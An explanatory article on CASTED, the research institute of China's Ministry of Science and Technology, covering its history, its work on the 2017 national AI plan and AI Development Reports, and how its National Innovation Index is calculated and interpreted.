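# CASTED: the think tank of China's science ministry and its work on AI

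## What CASTED is and where it sits in China's science ministry

The Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED; in Chinese 中国科学技术发展战略研究院) is a government think tank in Beijing. It belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), China's cabinet-level department for science policy, and does research for the people who write the country's science strategies. It studies innovation broadly and publishes the National Innovation Index, which ranks countries by their general capacity to innovate. AI is one of its many subjects. CASTED is one of several institutes that compile the China New Generation AI Development Report, a series that follows the national AI plan of July 2017, and some of its research relates to AI ethics rules and AI's effects on society.

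How much any of this affects policy is harder to determine. People who credit CASTED with influence mostly argue from its position, reasoning that the ministry presumably listens to an institute inside it. This is only a guess, though a sensible one, and it depends on what CASTED's position actually is.

### A ministry that plans fifteen years ahead

The ministry began in 1958, when the government merged two planning bodies into a State Science and Technology Commission. The commission nearly stopped working during the Cultural Revolution, came back in late 1977 and became the Ministry of Science and Technology in 1998. The ministry draws up policies and guidelines for science and promotes basic research. Its *Departments and Offices* (2018) listed a department for strategy and planning, another for policy, regulation and the innovation system, and others for fields such as basic research,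 high technology and rural development.

Long-term plans are a large part of Chinese science policy. The Japan Science and Technology Agency traces them back to 1956 in *China's Science and Technology Innovation Policies* (2026). The first plan ran to 1967, named twelve priority areas and included the programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. Others followed in 1963 and 1978. The plan the government announced in 2006 covered the fifteen years to 2020 and dealt with funding, talent and institutions as well as priority technologies. An outline from 2016 runs to 2030, and China also has five-year plans for science.

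This partly explains why the ministry has its own research institute. Officials who must write a fifteen-year plan need to know what the last one achieved, how China compares with other countries and which technologies might matter in ten years. These questions take a long time to research. A department that also has to run programmes will struggle to answer them, and a university has no particular duty to do so on time.

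A second reason is that the State Council, China's cabinet, leaves much for the ministries to decide. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes the council's strategy documents as aspirational "wish lists". Its example is the 2017 AI plan, which sets the goal of global leadership by 2030 without concrete measures for getting there. The ministries have considerable freedom in turning such goals into guidelines, regulations and action plans, often without direct input from the State Council or the Party's top leadership. A ministry with its own analysts is better placed to work out what a national strategy should mean in practice.

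The science ministry is the main regulator of AI research and development, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain, while the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial uses. The Cyberspace Administration favours stricter control of AI, but the two ministries generally prefer to give the technology room to develop. Because CASTED works for the science ministry, it is likely to approach AI first as a matter of research capacity and national development, and its view does not necessarily represent that of the Chinese government as a whole.

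### From research centre to academy

CASTED was founded in 1982 as the National Research Centre for Science and Technology for Development and took its present name in 2007, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED)*. A chart of Chinese science bodies by the Japan Science and Technology Agency confirms the succession, listing the older name in brackets after the newer one as 科学技術促進発展研究中心, roughly "research centre for promoting development through science and technology".

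The centre dates from 1982, when the ministry was still the State Science and Technology Commission, which had resumed work only a few years earlier. A national conference in 1978 had declared science and technology "the primary productive force". The leadership had decided that research should serve the economy but had not yet settled how, and the Party's Central Committee did not resolve to restructure the whole science system until 1985.

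China's Ministry of Science and Technology reported in *China Institute of Scientific and Technological Development Strategy Celebrates Its Establishment* (2008) that State Councilor Chen Zhili unveiled the institute's name plate on December 28, 2007, before more than 200 people from government departments, institutes and universities. The science minister, Wan Gang, and his predecessor, Xu Guanhua, both gave speeches. The 2007 change may have been related to the fifteen-year plan, which had come out the year before and which the ministry now had to carry out, but the ministry's notice doesn't mention a connection.

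The institute has appeared under different English names, which can confuse anyone looking it up. The ministry called it the "China Institute of Scientific and Technological Development Strategy" in the English title of that notice, and the Japanese chart has "Chinese Academy of Strategic Studies for S&T Development". Both are closer to the Chinese name than the English name CASTED now uses, which leaves out the word "strategy" (战略).

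The ministry gave the new institute four goals: to take part in the "top-level design" of the national science and technology strategy, to carry out and organise research on key strategic questions, to train a pool of specialists, and to build an open platform that would bring together resources for strategic research from elsewhere. Top-level design is a Chinese policy term for setting the overall structure of a policy from the centre before the details are worked out, so the ministry was promising the institute's researchers a role near the start of the process.

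Two details of the set-up make that promise somewhat more credible. First, Wan Gang was initially both minister and president of the institute, so he ran the think tank and was also its most important reader. This gave the institute easy access to the minister, but is unlikely to have encouraged it to tell him he was wrong, though no document from the founding offers evidence either way. Second, the ministry described the institute as a "large network centered around a small nucleus". A modest permanent staff would work with a wider circle of outside researchers, whom the institute would choose through open competition. The ministry did not specify the size of either group.

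### What it studies, and how the work reaches officials

CASTED's *Mission and Vision* (2021) describes the institute's purpose as supporting high-level decisions on science, technology and innovation. The themes it lists are theories of innovation, the national innovation system, institutional reform, the links between innovation and the economy, and "foresight and monitoring". Economists use "national innovation system" to mean the network of firms, laboratories, universities and government offices through which a country produces new technology. Foresight means organised attempts to judge which technologies are coming, and monitoring means tracking how a country or a policy is doing. AI is not among the themes, but tracking an AI plan and ranking countries are both forms of monitoring, so CASTED's best-known products are fairly ordinary work for the institute.

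The ministry wanted CASTED to select research topics by "combining national targets with free exploration", meaning that some topics come from government priorities and researchers choose others themselves. The small core staff then does the study alone or organises outsiders to do it.

An institute like CASTED would naturally produce studies commissioned by a department and internal reports to its leaders, but these are the products the public is least likely to see. The World Economic Forum does describe a role in drafting national plans, writing that CASTED supports government decisions by "participating in the top-level design" of national strategy and by undertaking key strategic research. However, that wording is nearly identical to the ministry's own from 2008, so it appears to repeat the institute's description of itself and should not count as independent confirmation. Neither text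 names a plan, or any part of one, that CASTED drafted.

Besides the index and the AI reports, CASTED's researchers write for Chinese journals. In a fairly typical article, *Orientation and role of national scientific research institutions* (2022), Fan Chunliang and Li Zhe examined what part state research institutes should play in the country's "strategic scientific and technological strength". Li works at CASTED, and Fan works at a similar institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, whose journal published the article. They reviewed the history of such institutes in China and abroad, with cases including the Chinese space programme and the American national laboratories, drew lessons from the previous ten years and proposed reforms.

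Fan and Li open by noting that a Party plenum and the current five-year plan had already made "strategic strength" a priority. They then tried to spell out what the phrase means. This work is useful and may well influence what officials do next, but it is poor evidence that the idea came from CASTED. The same caution applies whenever a CASTED paper and a government document agree.

Policy experts from government think tanks also take a direct part in Chinese AI policymaking, often through seats on official committees, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, so a ministry institute has an advantage. But Qiao-Franco and van Beek stress that companies, academics and the public have a say too, and that no single route leads to a policy.

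CASTED also takes part in meetings and exchanges. It describes cooperation with institutes in China and abroad as part of its mission, and it has a profile on the World Economic Forum's site. ROR's *International Research and Training Centre for Science and Technology Strategy* (2025), an entry in a public registry of research organisations, lists a Beijing centre whose website is on CASTED's domain, which suggests that CASTED has a training arm too. Such contacts help ideas move between China and other countries, but they probably influence Chinese officials more slowly and less directly than a memo does.

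### The neighbours: ISTIC and the AI research centre

CASTED is one of fifteen bodies that China's Ministry of Science and Technology lists under *Affiliated Agencies*. The others include the office for the national science awards, a centre for evaluating science programmes, the Chinese office for the international fusion reactor ITER, and a logistics centre. Readers are most likely to confuse CASTED with another body on the list, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), because both produce analysis for the ministry. ISTIC works with scientific literature and data, while CASTED is a strategy institute. The Japan Science and Technology Agency also shows them as separate bodies. An AI study by ISTIC is therefore not a CASTED study, even when the ministry supports both.

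The ministry also has a research centre specifically for AI, the New Generation AI Development Research Center (科技部新一代人工智能发展研究中心), which adds to the confusion. Its name echoes the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which suggests that the ministry created it with the plan in mind. The centre existed by 2018, when Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, became an "invited expert" there, according to *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from BrainCog, the brain-inspired AI project he leads. Zeng has sat on several ethics bodies and chairs an ethics committee at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the centre evidently draws on people from outside the ministry, much as CASTED was meant to do with its network.

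The centre is not on the ministry's list of fifteen agencies. Its absence is more consistent with a unit inside another institute, or one that borrows staff from several, than with a free-standing organisation, but it doesn't prove either. Readers would therefore need to check who employs a speaker or author from the centre before linking their speech or paper to CASTED.

The ministry also has a separate AI expert committee, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which it set up in 2019 to develop an ethical framework for AI research. Zeng lists his membership of the committee separately from his role at the centre. Qiao-Franco and van Beek say the committee is made up of ministry officials and experts from government think tanks. They give the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an institute for AI governance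 at Tsinghua University as examples of the institutions involved, but not CASTED.

### The 2023 reform

In March 2023 the Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that ranks above the ministries and coordinates science policy across government, research institutes and industry. The commission took over strategic planning and policymaking from the science ministry. It first met in July 2023, but Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's role as its leader became public only in June 2024.

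The ministry also no longer evaluates and manages individual research projects, but it still supervises programmes by guiding them, checking that they go ahead and assessing their results. It lost several agencies as well. The administration for foreign experts went to the labour ministry, the rural technology centre to the agriculture ministry, and the biotechnology centre to the health commission. The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, received the centres for high-technology research and for sustainable development.

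The loss of strategic planning could be serious for CASTED, because taking part in national strategy was the first of its founding goals and its parent ministry no longer has the final say on that strategy. But the reform also made the ministry the commission's office, which the science minister, Yin Hejun, directs with a vice minister as his deputy. The Party now makes the decisions, while presumably the same officials as before still do much of the preparation. If so, CASTED's work may go through fewer steps to reach the leadership than it did when the ministry was an ordinary department. The commission may also prefer other advisers. The published structure allows for both, but the first seems somewhat more likely, because an office that must prepare strategy for a vice premier has good reason to use the strategy institute it already owns.

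The ministry's new duties include assessing results, which requires monitoring. CASTED lists monitoring among its themes, although the ministry has an evaluation centre that does part of this work.

CASTED stayed under the ministry after the reform. It is still on the ministry's list of agencies, which is undated but must be later than the reform because it no longer includes the rural, biotechnology, high-technology and sustainable-development centres. The list gives only the agencies' names, without directors or staff numbers. Wan Gang was both minister and president of the institute in its founding years, but this does not show who runs it in 2026.

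## The 2017 national AI plan and the reports that track it

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is one of the likelier places to find CASTED's influence on Chinese AI policy, if it has had any. CASTED's parent ministry probably led the drafting and then took charge of carrying the plan out, and CASTED later helped to compile a report on its progress. There is much better evidence for CASTED's part in the reporting than for any part in the drafting.

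China already had AI policies before the 2017 plan. Jeffrey Ding's Oxford report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) lists an AI plan that four agencies issued for 2016 to 2018, a 2016 robotics plan, and local schemes such as a $5 billion fund in Tianjin. The State Council's plan turned these scattered efforts into a national priority with target dates.

### Targets and tasks

The plan has three stages, quoted below from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University, translates Chinese technology policy.

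| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | An initial system of laws and norms, and the ability to assess AI security |
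| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws and norms |

The money targets are less precise than they look. Ding calculated that the 2020 target meant growing the core industry tenfold in about three years, but he took his starting figure from a market research firm and had to assume that the State Council used a similar one. He also found the line between the core industry and related industries unclear, so whether China met a target depends partly on what counts as AI.

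Under the plan, a high-level leading group on science reform coordinates all the work. The science ministry runs the major research projects with other departments and hosts the office responsible for advancing the plan. The research follows a formula called "1 + N". The "1" is a new megaproject on basic theory and widely shared technologies, which also includes research on AI's economic and social impact. The "N" covers programmes in fields such as chips, brain science and robotics that are meant to support the megaproject.

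The State Council also asked for annual and mid-term assessments of the plan, a committee to advise on AI strategy, and support for "all kinds of think tanks" studying major AI questions. CASTED was an obvious candidate for some of this work because it already did monitoring and strategy research for the ministry, though the passage doesn't name any particular think tank.

The ministry announced the advisory committee on November 15, 2017, at a meeting that also launched a promotion office with members from 15 ministries and commissions. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, lists 27 members. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering heads the committee. Sixteen others also belong to one of the two national academies, five come from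 industry, and the rest are researchers and professors. CASTED does not appear in CSET's overview. Even membership may not have meant steady influence, because Chinese media reported only one later event that the whole committee attended, a work conference in February 2019.

### Who drafted the plan

The plan doesn't list its authors, so outsiders have to infer who drafted it. Matt Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, calls the science ministry "likely the lead author". He has no doubt that the ministry led the plan's implementation, but he warns that parts of his guide are informed speculation.

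If Sheehan is right, CASTED's own ministry drafted the plan. In that case, CASTED staff quite plausibly contributed, since the ministry created the institute to help with national strategy. Wan Gang, a former head of CASTED, was also still the science minister when the plan came out.

But the best-documented source of the plan's technical ideas is the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national body of senior engineers. In July 2016 the government announced 15 science megaprojects for the period to 2030. The academy proposed another, "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", and the government added it in February 2017, five months before the plan. Pan Yunhe, who later chaired the plan's advisory committee, wrote a book from the academy's AI 2.0 study. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, it covers five driving forces of new-generation AI: big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, collective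 intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous unmanned systems. Nearly the same five appear, in the same order, among the plan's goals for 2020.

If the book came out after the plan, some of the match could be because Pan adopted official wording. The academy still very probably supplied much of the technical content, because its proposal came first and Pan's later appointment is consistent with this.

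Ding cites two professors who also advised on the plan. They said that when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, it was a "Sputnik moment" that made the government rethink its AI strategy.

None of these accounts mentions a CASTED study behind the plan or quotes a CASTED researcher on the drafting. People who draft Chinese AI plans do sometimes discuss the work publicly. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, helped draft the State Council's 2025 "AI+" initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the economy, and later discussed the process in an interview, as the newsletter ChinaTalk reported. The lack of any such statement from CASTED is only slight evidence against a large role, because a ministry's own staff may well write without credit. If CASTED did help, its expertise would have suited the sections on employment,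 regulation and evaluation better than the technical ones, but this is a guess based on what the institute does.

### The AI Development Report

The link becomes firmer after 2017. The China New Generation AI Development Report (中国新一代人工智能发展报告) has publicly documented editions from 2019 and 2020. Both came out at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, a yearly Shanghai event on science and innovation.

CASTED worked on the 2020 edition, released on October 22 of that year. According to Xinhua's *China's AI-related patent filings register double-digit growth* (2020), researchers from more than ten organisations compiled it. CASTED is the only one Xinhua named, so it probably had a prominent part, though Xinhua did not say what each organisation did.

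CASTED's part in the 2019 edition is unconfirmed. *Experts say more work needed on AI* (Xing, 2019), a China Daily article about the release on May 24, credits the ministry's AI research centre and quotes its deputy director, Li Xiuquan, but does not mention CASTED. The article doesn't give the report's exact title, although the subject, forum and ministry all fit. CASTED researchers may have worked on the report under the centre's name, but the article is not evidence that they did.

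According to the 2019 report, researchers published more than 300,000 AI papers worldwide from 2013 to 2018. About 74,000 came from China and 52,000 from the United States, or roughly a quarter and a sixth of the total. The United States led in citation impact, number of patents, and the size of its companies and funds. The report also counted twelve countries abroad that had announced national AI strategies in 2018 and eleven more that were preparing them.

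The 2020 edition gave yearly figures. China published 28,700 AI papers in 2019, up 12.4 percent, and received more than 30,000 AI patent filings, up 52.4 percent. Dividing by the growth rates gives the 2018 levels:

- papers: 28,700 ÷ 1.124 ≈ 25,500
- patent filings: 30,000 ÷ 1.524 ≈ 19,700

China therefore added about 3,200 papers and at least 10,000 patent filings in a single year. Patent filings grew about four times as fast as papers, which could mean that research was moving into products, or that companies had found new reasons to file.

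The figures in the two editions can't safely be joined into one series. If China published 25,500 papers in 2018 alone, that year would account for more than a third of the 74,000 papers from 2013 to 2018, leaving fewer than 10,000 a year for the other five. That is possible in such a fast-growing field, but the compilers may also have changed their database or their definition of an AI paper, and neither news report explains the method. The education figures have a similar problem. Xing reported in 2019 that more than 30 universities had opened AI schools, but a year later Xinhua reported 11 universities with AI colleges or research institutes. Xinhua's figure may include only new ones.

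Whether the series continued after 2020 is unclear.

### What the counts show and what they miss

Counts of papers and patents are easy to collect and compare across countries. They are decent evidence of how many people work on AI, how fast the field is growing and where it is concentrated. The 2020 report found, for instance, that 83 percent of China's AI companies were in the regions around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao area.

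They are much weaker evidence of quality. A patent filing is only an application, which may be rejected or never used, and a paper counts once regardless of its influence. Citations help with this, and the 2020 compilers reported that China had produced 21 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers of the previous five years, the second-highest number. But a hundred papers is a very small sample of the field. Zou (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Research in Figures*, found that China published far more AI papers than any other country, but that their average quality lagged behind the best.

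Official targets can widen this gap. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US National Intelligence University monograph with information up to the end of 2020, Richard Uber observed that Chinese industries often meet the numerical goals in national plans. He suspected that in AI such goals were encouraging quantity over quality. For example, a researcher who needs more papers can raise the national total by splitting one good result into three weak papers.

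The plan's clearest numerical targets are for industrial output in yuan, but the figures from the reports that reached the news were mostly counts of papers, patents and university programmes. These don't show whether China hit its 2020 target.

Another concern is that the ministry was reporting on a plan it was carrying out itself. The 2019 edition was still fairly candid about China's weaknesses, so it was probably not written only to please the minister. It said that China lacked basic theoretical research and that its universities and companies worked together too little. Li said that AI research stayed largely inside universities, so few results became commercial products.

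By 2022, according to *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. China led in face recognition and published more AI research than any other country. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies turned out to be well behind in the kind of AI that suddenly mattered most. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which in Singer and Sheehan's judgement put Chinese models at the global frontier. The paper counts of 2019 would not have helped anyone foresee either the gap or the recovery.

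Comparing leading models is therefore a better guide to China's position than counting papers, at least for general-purpose AI. Chinese officials have also begun to measure other things, such as adoption. The AI+ initiative, in CSET's translation, sets a 2027 target of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents. In its yearly survey, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, similarly describes AI as moving from being capable to being useful. By these standards, the 2019 and 2020 figures are mainly of historical interest.

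### Reports with nearly the same name

A search for later editions also turns up other reports that are easy to mistake for this one. The closest match comes from the China Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, which is linked to Nankai University in Tianjin. The institute's Chinese name ends in the same seven characters as CASTED's (发展战略研究院, "development strategy research institute"), and the title of its annual report differs from that of the AI Development Report only by the words 科技产业 ("technology industry").

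The Nankai institute mainly studies companies. The 2019 edition of its report counted 745 AI companies in China, about 22 percent of the world total, against 1,446 in the United States, according to the Huanqiu news article *我国人工智能经济将迎来黄金发展期*. By the 2021 edition, the fourth in a row, the sample had grown to 2,205 companies. An accompanying index ranked Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai highest among the provinces, according to Nankai University's *The China Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies Released Two* (2021). The series ran until at least 2024, when 中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院's *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）* (2024) covered the age, location and staff size of AI companies, among other things.

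In the Nankai institute's 2019 count, Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai and Zhejiang together had 83 percent of China's AI companies. The 2020 AI Development Report gave the same share for its three regions, which cover an overlapping but not identical area. The match may be due to shared data or coincidence.

A joint centre of Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (清华-工程院知识智能联合研究中心) produced *人工智能发展报告2019* ("AI Development Report 2019"), which has a different purpose. It explains the history, leading researchers and important papers of each subfield of AI. It also supports a remark Li made the same year, that the research link between China and the United States was the strongest in the world. The centre counted 541 joint papers by Chinese and American researchers, compared with 116 for China and Singapore, the next pair on its list.

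### How foreign analysts read this material

Most foreign readers depend on a few translators to follow Chinese AI policy. DigiChina published a full English translation of the 2017 plan twelve days after its release. Ding edits ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations, and CSET translates government documents and adds notes on the people in them.

CASTED barely appears in this work. One CSET list has six translations of texts from several Chinese government bodies, none of them from CASTED. They include the adviser profiles, the science ministry's rules for cities that want to become AI pilot zones, and guidelines for companies that build open AI platforms. Sheehan's guide discusses institutes and standards bodies below the ministries, including CAICT, but not CASTED. Translators presumably prefer documents with some official force, which a think tank's article lacks until a ministry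 acts on it.

Analysts also disagree about how much texts by state researchers reveal about the government's intentions. Uber stresses central direction and writes that "party guidance permeates through academia and private industry". On this view, a paper from a ministry's own institute should be a fair guide to official thinking. DigiChina and ChinAI made a more modest case when they jointly translated a lecture on AI that Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to the standing committee of China's legislature. They published it as Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. The title is well chosen because senior officials certainly heard the lecture, but it is much less certain that they agreed with it. Even the audience for CASTED's reports is mostly unknown.

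Ding argues that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursue their own interests, so Chinese AI policy is not a single top-down project. He sees the State Council's plan as only one part of that policy. A ministry think tank may therefore be arguing for its ministry's share of the work as much as describing a settled policy.

A dispute over generative AI rules in 2023 supports Ding's view. The Cyberspace Administration published a very strict draft in April of that year. Singer and Sheehan describe how Chinese scholars held roundtables and wrote articles proposing specific changes, many of which appeared in the final version in July. The articles were a poor guide to the government's intent in April but a largely accurate one by July. Expert writing in China can be a good sign of where a policy might go, especially when it disagrees with the current draft.

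Which ministry the experts work for also matters. In 2019 the science ministry led on AI, so a report from its institutes came from close to the centre of policy. The Cyberspace Administration took over most AI regulation from 2020. After ChatGPT, the leadership chose the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy, and it now also leads the AI+ initiative. Sheehan thinks the science ministry still matters for advising top leaders on the long-term direction of AI. CASTED papers on that subject would now be the most worth translating.

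## The National Innovation Index

The National Innovation Index is CASTED's own work, unlike the AI Development Report, which several institutes compile. CASTED began developing the index in 2006, the first year of the government's fifteen-year science plan, to track China's progress towards becoming an "innovative country". It has published reports on the index since 2011.

CASTED released the latest edition (2025) at the Zhongguancun Forum, a yearly technology event in Beijing. GMT8 Press' *China ranks 9th in the world in the overall National Innovation Index* (2026) dates the release to March 29, 2026. According to Zhang, a reporter for the state broadcaster CCTV, CASTED compared 60 countries on 43 indicators and ranked China ninth with 67.2 points. The top ten were the United States, Switzerland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Denmark, South Korea, China and the Netherlands.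 China did relatively well on resources, knowledge creation and innovation by companies, and less well on governance and performance, meaning the economic results of innovation.

### How CASTED calculates the score

CASTED's *国家创新指数报告2015* (2016) ("National Innovation Index Report 2015") explains the index's method and covers 40 countries, using 30 indicators. It describes the 40 as the world's largest spenders on research and development (R&D), together accounting for more than 97 percent of the total. They can only roughly be the largest spenders, because they include Iceland, which spent just $320 million.

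The indicators belong to five dimensions. China's results in that edition were:

| Dimension | Examples of indicators | China's rank | China's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | R&D spending as a share of GDP, university enrolment | 27th | 55.4 |
| Knowledge creation | Papers per 10,000 researchers, patent applications relative to GDP | 12th | 67.2 |
| Enterprise innovation | Business R&D relative to value added, share of researchers who work in companies | 12th | 56.6 |
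| Performance | Labour productivity, GDP per unit of energy | 11th | 47.9 |
| Environment | Protection of intellectual property, access to venture capital | 19th | 81.4 |

Each of the first four dimensions has five statistical indicators, with data from bodies such as the World Bank and the OECD. The environment dimension has ten indicators, all from the World Economic Forum's *Global Competitiveness Report*. Most of these ten are survey answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

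Since the indicators come in different units, CASTED first converts each one to a scale on which the best country gets 100:

indicator score = 100 × (country's value ÷ highest value among all the countries)

In 2014, for example, South Korea spent 4.29 percent of its GDP on R&D, more than any other country on the list, so it scored 100. China spent 2.05 percent and scored 100 × 2.05 ÷ 4.29 = 47.8. On energy, China produced $3.15 of GDP per kilogram of oil equivalent, compared with $25.64 in Switzerland, the leader, so China scored 12.3.

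Greece came last on innovation environment in CASTED's *国家创新指数报告2013* (2014) but still scored 54.7 points. The published scores therefore don't fit the method some indexes use, which gives the worst country zero instead of measuring every country against the best.

CASTED then averages the indicators within each dimension and averages the five dimension scores, using equal weights at both steps. Each statistical indicator therefore counts for one twenty-fifth of the total, and each environment indicator for one fiftieth. If China had matched South Korea's R&D share, its average would have risen by about two points.

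A plain average can't be the end of the calculation, though. In the 2013 report the United States had a total of exactly 100 even though it led only two of the five dimensions. The dimension scores in that report make it possible to work out the last step:

- China: (49.8 + 57.2 + 51.8 + 43.7 + 84.2) ÷ 5 = 57.3
- United States: (100 + 67.0 + 83.6 + 100 + 89.1) ÷ 5 = 87.9
- China relative to the United States: 100 × 57.3 ÷ 87.9 = 65.2

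China's published score was 65.2. CASTED evidently divides each country's average by that of the leader, the United States, so the score is a percentage of the American result.

### Why the rank rose and the score did not

China was 18th with 68.6 points in the 2015 report and ninth with 67.2 ten years later. The editions in between explain part of this:

| Edition | Countries | China's rank | China's score |
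|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 40 | 19th | 65.2 |
| 2014 | 40 | 19th | 68.4 |
| 2015 | 40 | 18th | 68.6 |
| 2016–2017 | 40 | 17th | – |
| 2022–2023 | 40 | 10th | 72.7 |
| 2024 | – | 10th | – |
| 2025 | 60 | 9th | 67.2 |

The 17th place comes from Xinhua's *China Moves Higher in Global Innovation Index* (2017). *China Rises to Top 10 Innovative Countries* (Chen, 2023) reported that China had gained three places and 1.9 points in the 2022–2023 edition compared with the previous one. So the score rose with the rank while CASTED compared the same number of countries. The 5.5-point fall came after CASTED had added 20 countries, raised the number of indicators to 43 and replaced the environment dimension with governance.

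Adding countries can lower the scores of those already in the index, because a newcomer with the highest value on an indicator leaves the others further from the best. Part of this effect cancels out, since the leader also loses points and CASTED measures each country's total against the leader's. New indicators may have mattered more, and the United States may also have pulled ahead on some of them. CASTED's published results aren't enough to separate these causes.

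A score also means little without other countries' scores for comparison. In the 2013 report, 67.2 points would have put China 19th, just behind Belgium. In the 2025 report the same score put it ninth, so most of its competitors must also have been further behind the leader than before. The rank is therefore a better guide to China's position among countries, while the score indicates its distance from the United States under that year's rules.

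CASTED separately measures China's progress against its own past by setting its level in an earlier year to 100. On this scale China rose from 100 in 2010 to 130 in 2014, while gaining only two places in the ranking.

Wu (2023), in *国家创新指数报告发布,中国排名上升至世界第10位*, gives the usual account of China's climb from 38th in 2000 to 20th in 2011 and then to tenth, but the earlier ranks were probably calculated with older methods. CASTED changed seven indicators for the 2013 report, and by the 2015 report it had recalculated China's performance ranks for earlier years, moving the 2009 rank, for instance, from sixth to 24th. Yet China's overall ranks from 2005 to 2011 are identical in the two reports. Performance makes up a fifth of the total score, so it is hard to believe that a proper recalculation would have left them all unchanged.

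Something similar seems to have happened more recently, when China rose from 21st on resources in the 2022–2023 edition to fifth in the next, according to People's Daily's *中国创新指数排名世界第10位* (2025). A country's research budget and workforce don't change that quickly. The newer edition included basic research as a share of R&D spending, which was not among the 30 indicators of 2015, but China ranked only 34th on that, so other changes must explain the jump. The method could easily account for a gain of one or two places between editions, but China's overall rise over two decades is too large to be explained that way.

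### Where AI comes in

None of the 30 indicators in the 2015 report concerns AI. Zhang's account of the 2025 edition doesn't list all 43 indicators, but none of the figures it gives is about AI. AI research affects the result only indirectly, through the AI papers and patents counted in the national totals. The R&D spending figures in the 2025 report are for 2023, so China's ninth place is almost no guide to the AI models its companies have released since.

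One of the eleven people who wrote the 2013 report on CASTED's index was Li Xiuquan (李修全). A Li Xiuquan was deputy director of the ministry's AI research centre when it presented the 2019 AI report. They are probably the same person, which would make it more plausible that CASTED and the centre share staff.

A separate index, the Global AI Innovation Index, ranks countries in AI. ISTIC, the ministry's information institute, compiles it with Peking University, and CASTED is not one of its publishers. The two indexes are easy to confuse because both come from institutes under the same ministry and have "innovation index" in their names. In the 2025 edition of the AI index, the United States scored 77.97 and China 58.01. The gap between them had narrowed from 22.02 points to 19.96.

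CASTED has scaled its scores so that the leader gets 100. ISTIC and Peking University give the leader 77.97, so their totals aren't percentages of the top country's score. China's AI score is about 74 percent of the American one, compared with 67 percent in CASTED's general index, if CASTED still scales to the leader. This fits the common view that AI is one of China's stronger fields, but the comparison is loose because a different scale would give a different ratio.

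ISTIC and Peking University released a 2026 edition on July 17 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It covers 46 countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026). The general findings Xinhua reported include that AI infrastructure is still expanding, that energy supply is a new factor in its future growth, and that companies are moving from general-purpose models to specialised uses. Xinhua gave no country scores, so its article doesn't show whether the gap narrowed again.

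### Grading its own country

CASTED has an obvious reason to find improvement, because it belongs to the ministry whose work the index partly measures. The national science plan for 2011 to 2015 also set a target for China's place in the index, 18th by 2015. In the 2013 report, CASTED warned that reaching the target would not be easy. Two editions later, it ranked China 18th, 0.7 points ahead of Australia, and marked the target as met. Xinhua reported in 2017 that the next goal was 15th or better by 2020.

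CASTED would find it difficult to make up the data, because most of them come from international organisations and anyone can check them. It has much more freedom in choosing the indicators. Four of the 20 statistical indicators in the 2015 report are shares of a world total, such as a country's share of all R&D spending. China ranked between second and sixth on these because it is so large. It ranked 37th out of 40 on papers per researcher and 39th on labour productivity, which both adjust for size. CASTED could lift China several places just by using more shares of world totals and fewer indicators that adjust for size.

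For the 2013 report, CASTED dropped the value of high-tech output and exports from the index, on which a big manufacturing country does well, and added measures of efficiency. China's performance rank fell from fifth to 14th. CASTED acknowledged that the revision had caused the fall and argued that the new result was closer to China's real situation. This is good evidence that CASTED was not just choosing measures that flattered China, though China's overall rank still rose by one place that year.

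CASTED also publishes results that are unflattering to China. In the 2015 report, China's environment rank fell from 13th to 19th, and its rank for protecting intellectual property fell from 25th to 32nd. *Innovation index report* (Wang, 2016) reports that Wu Yishan, CASTED's deputy director, responded by calling for stronger protection. According to the same edition of the index, China would miss the plan's target of spending 2.2 percent of GDP on R&D. More recently, the contents list of the English edition, which the bookseller Purple Culture reproduces in *National Innovation Index Report 2024*, includes the heading "China needs further improvement on innovation environment".

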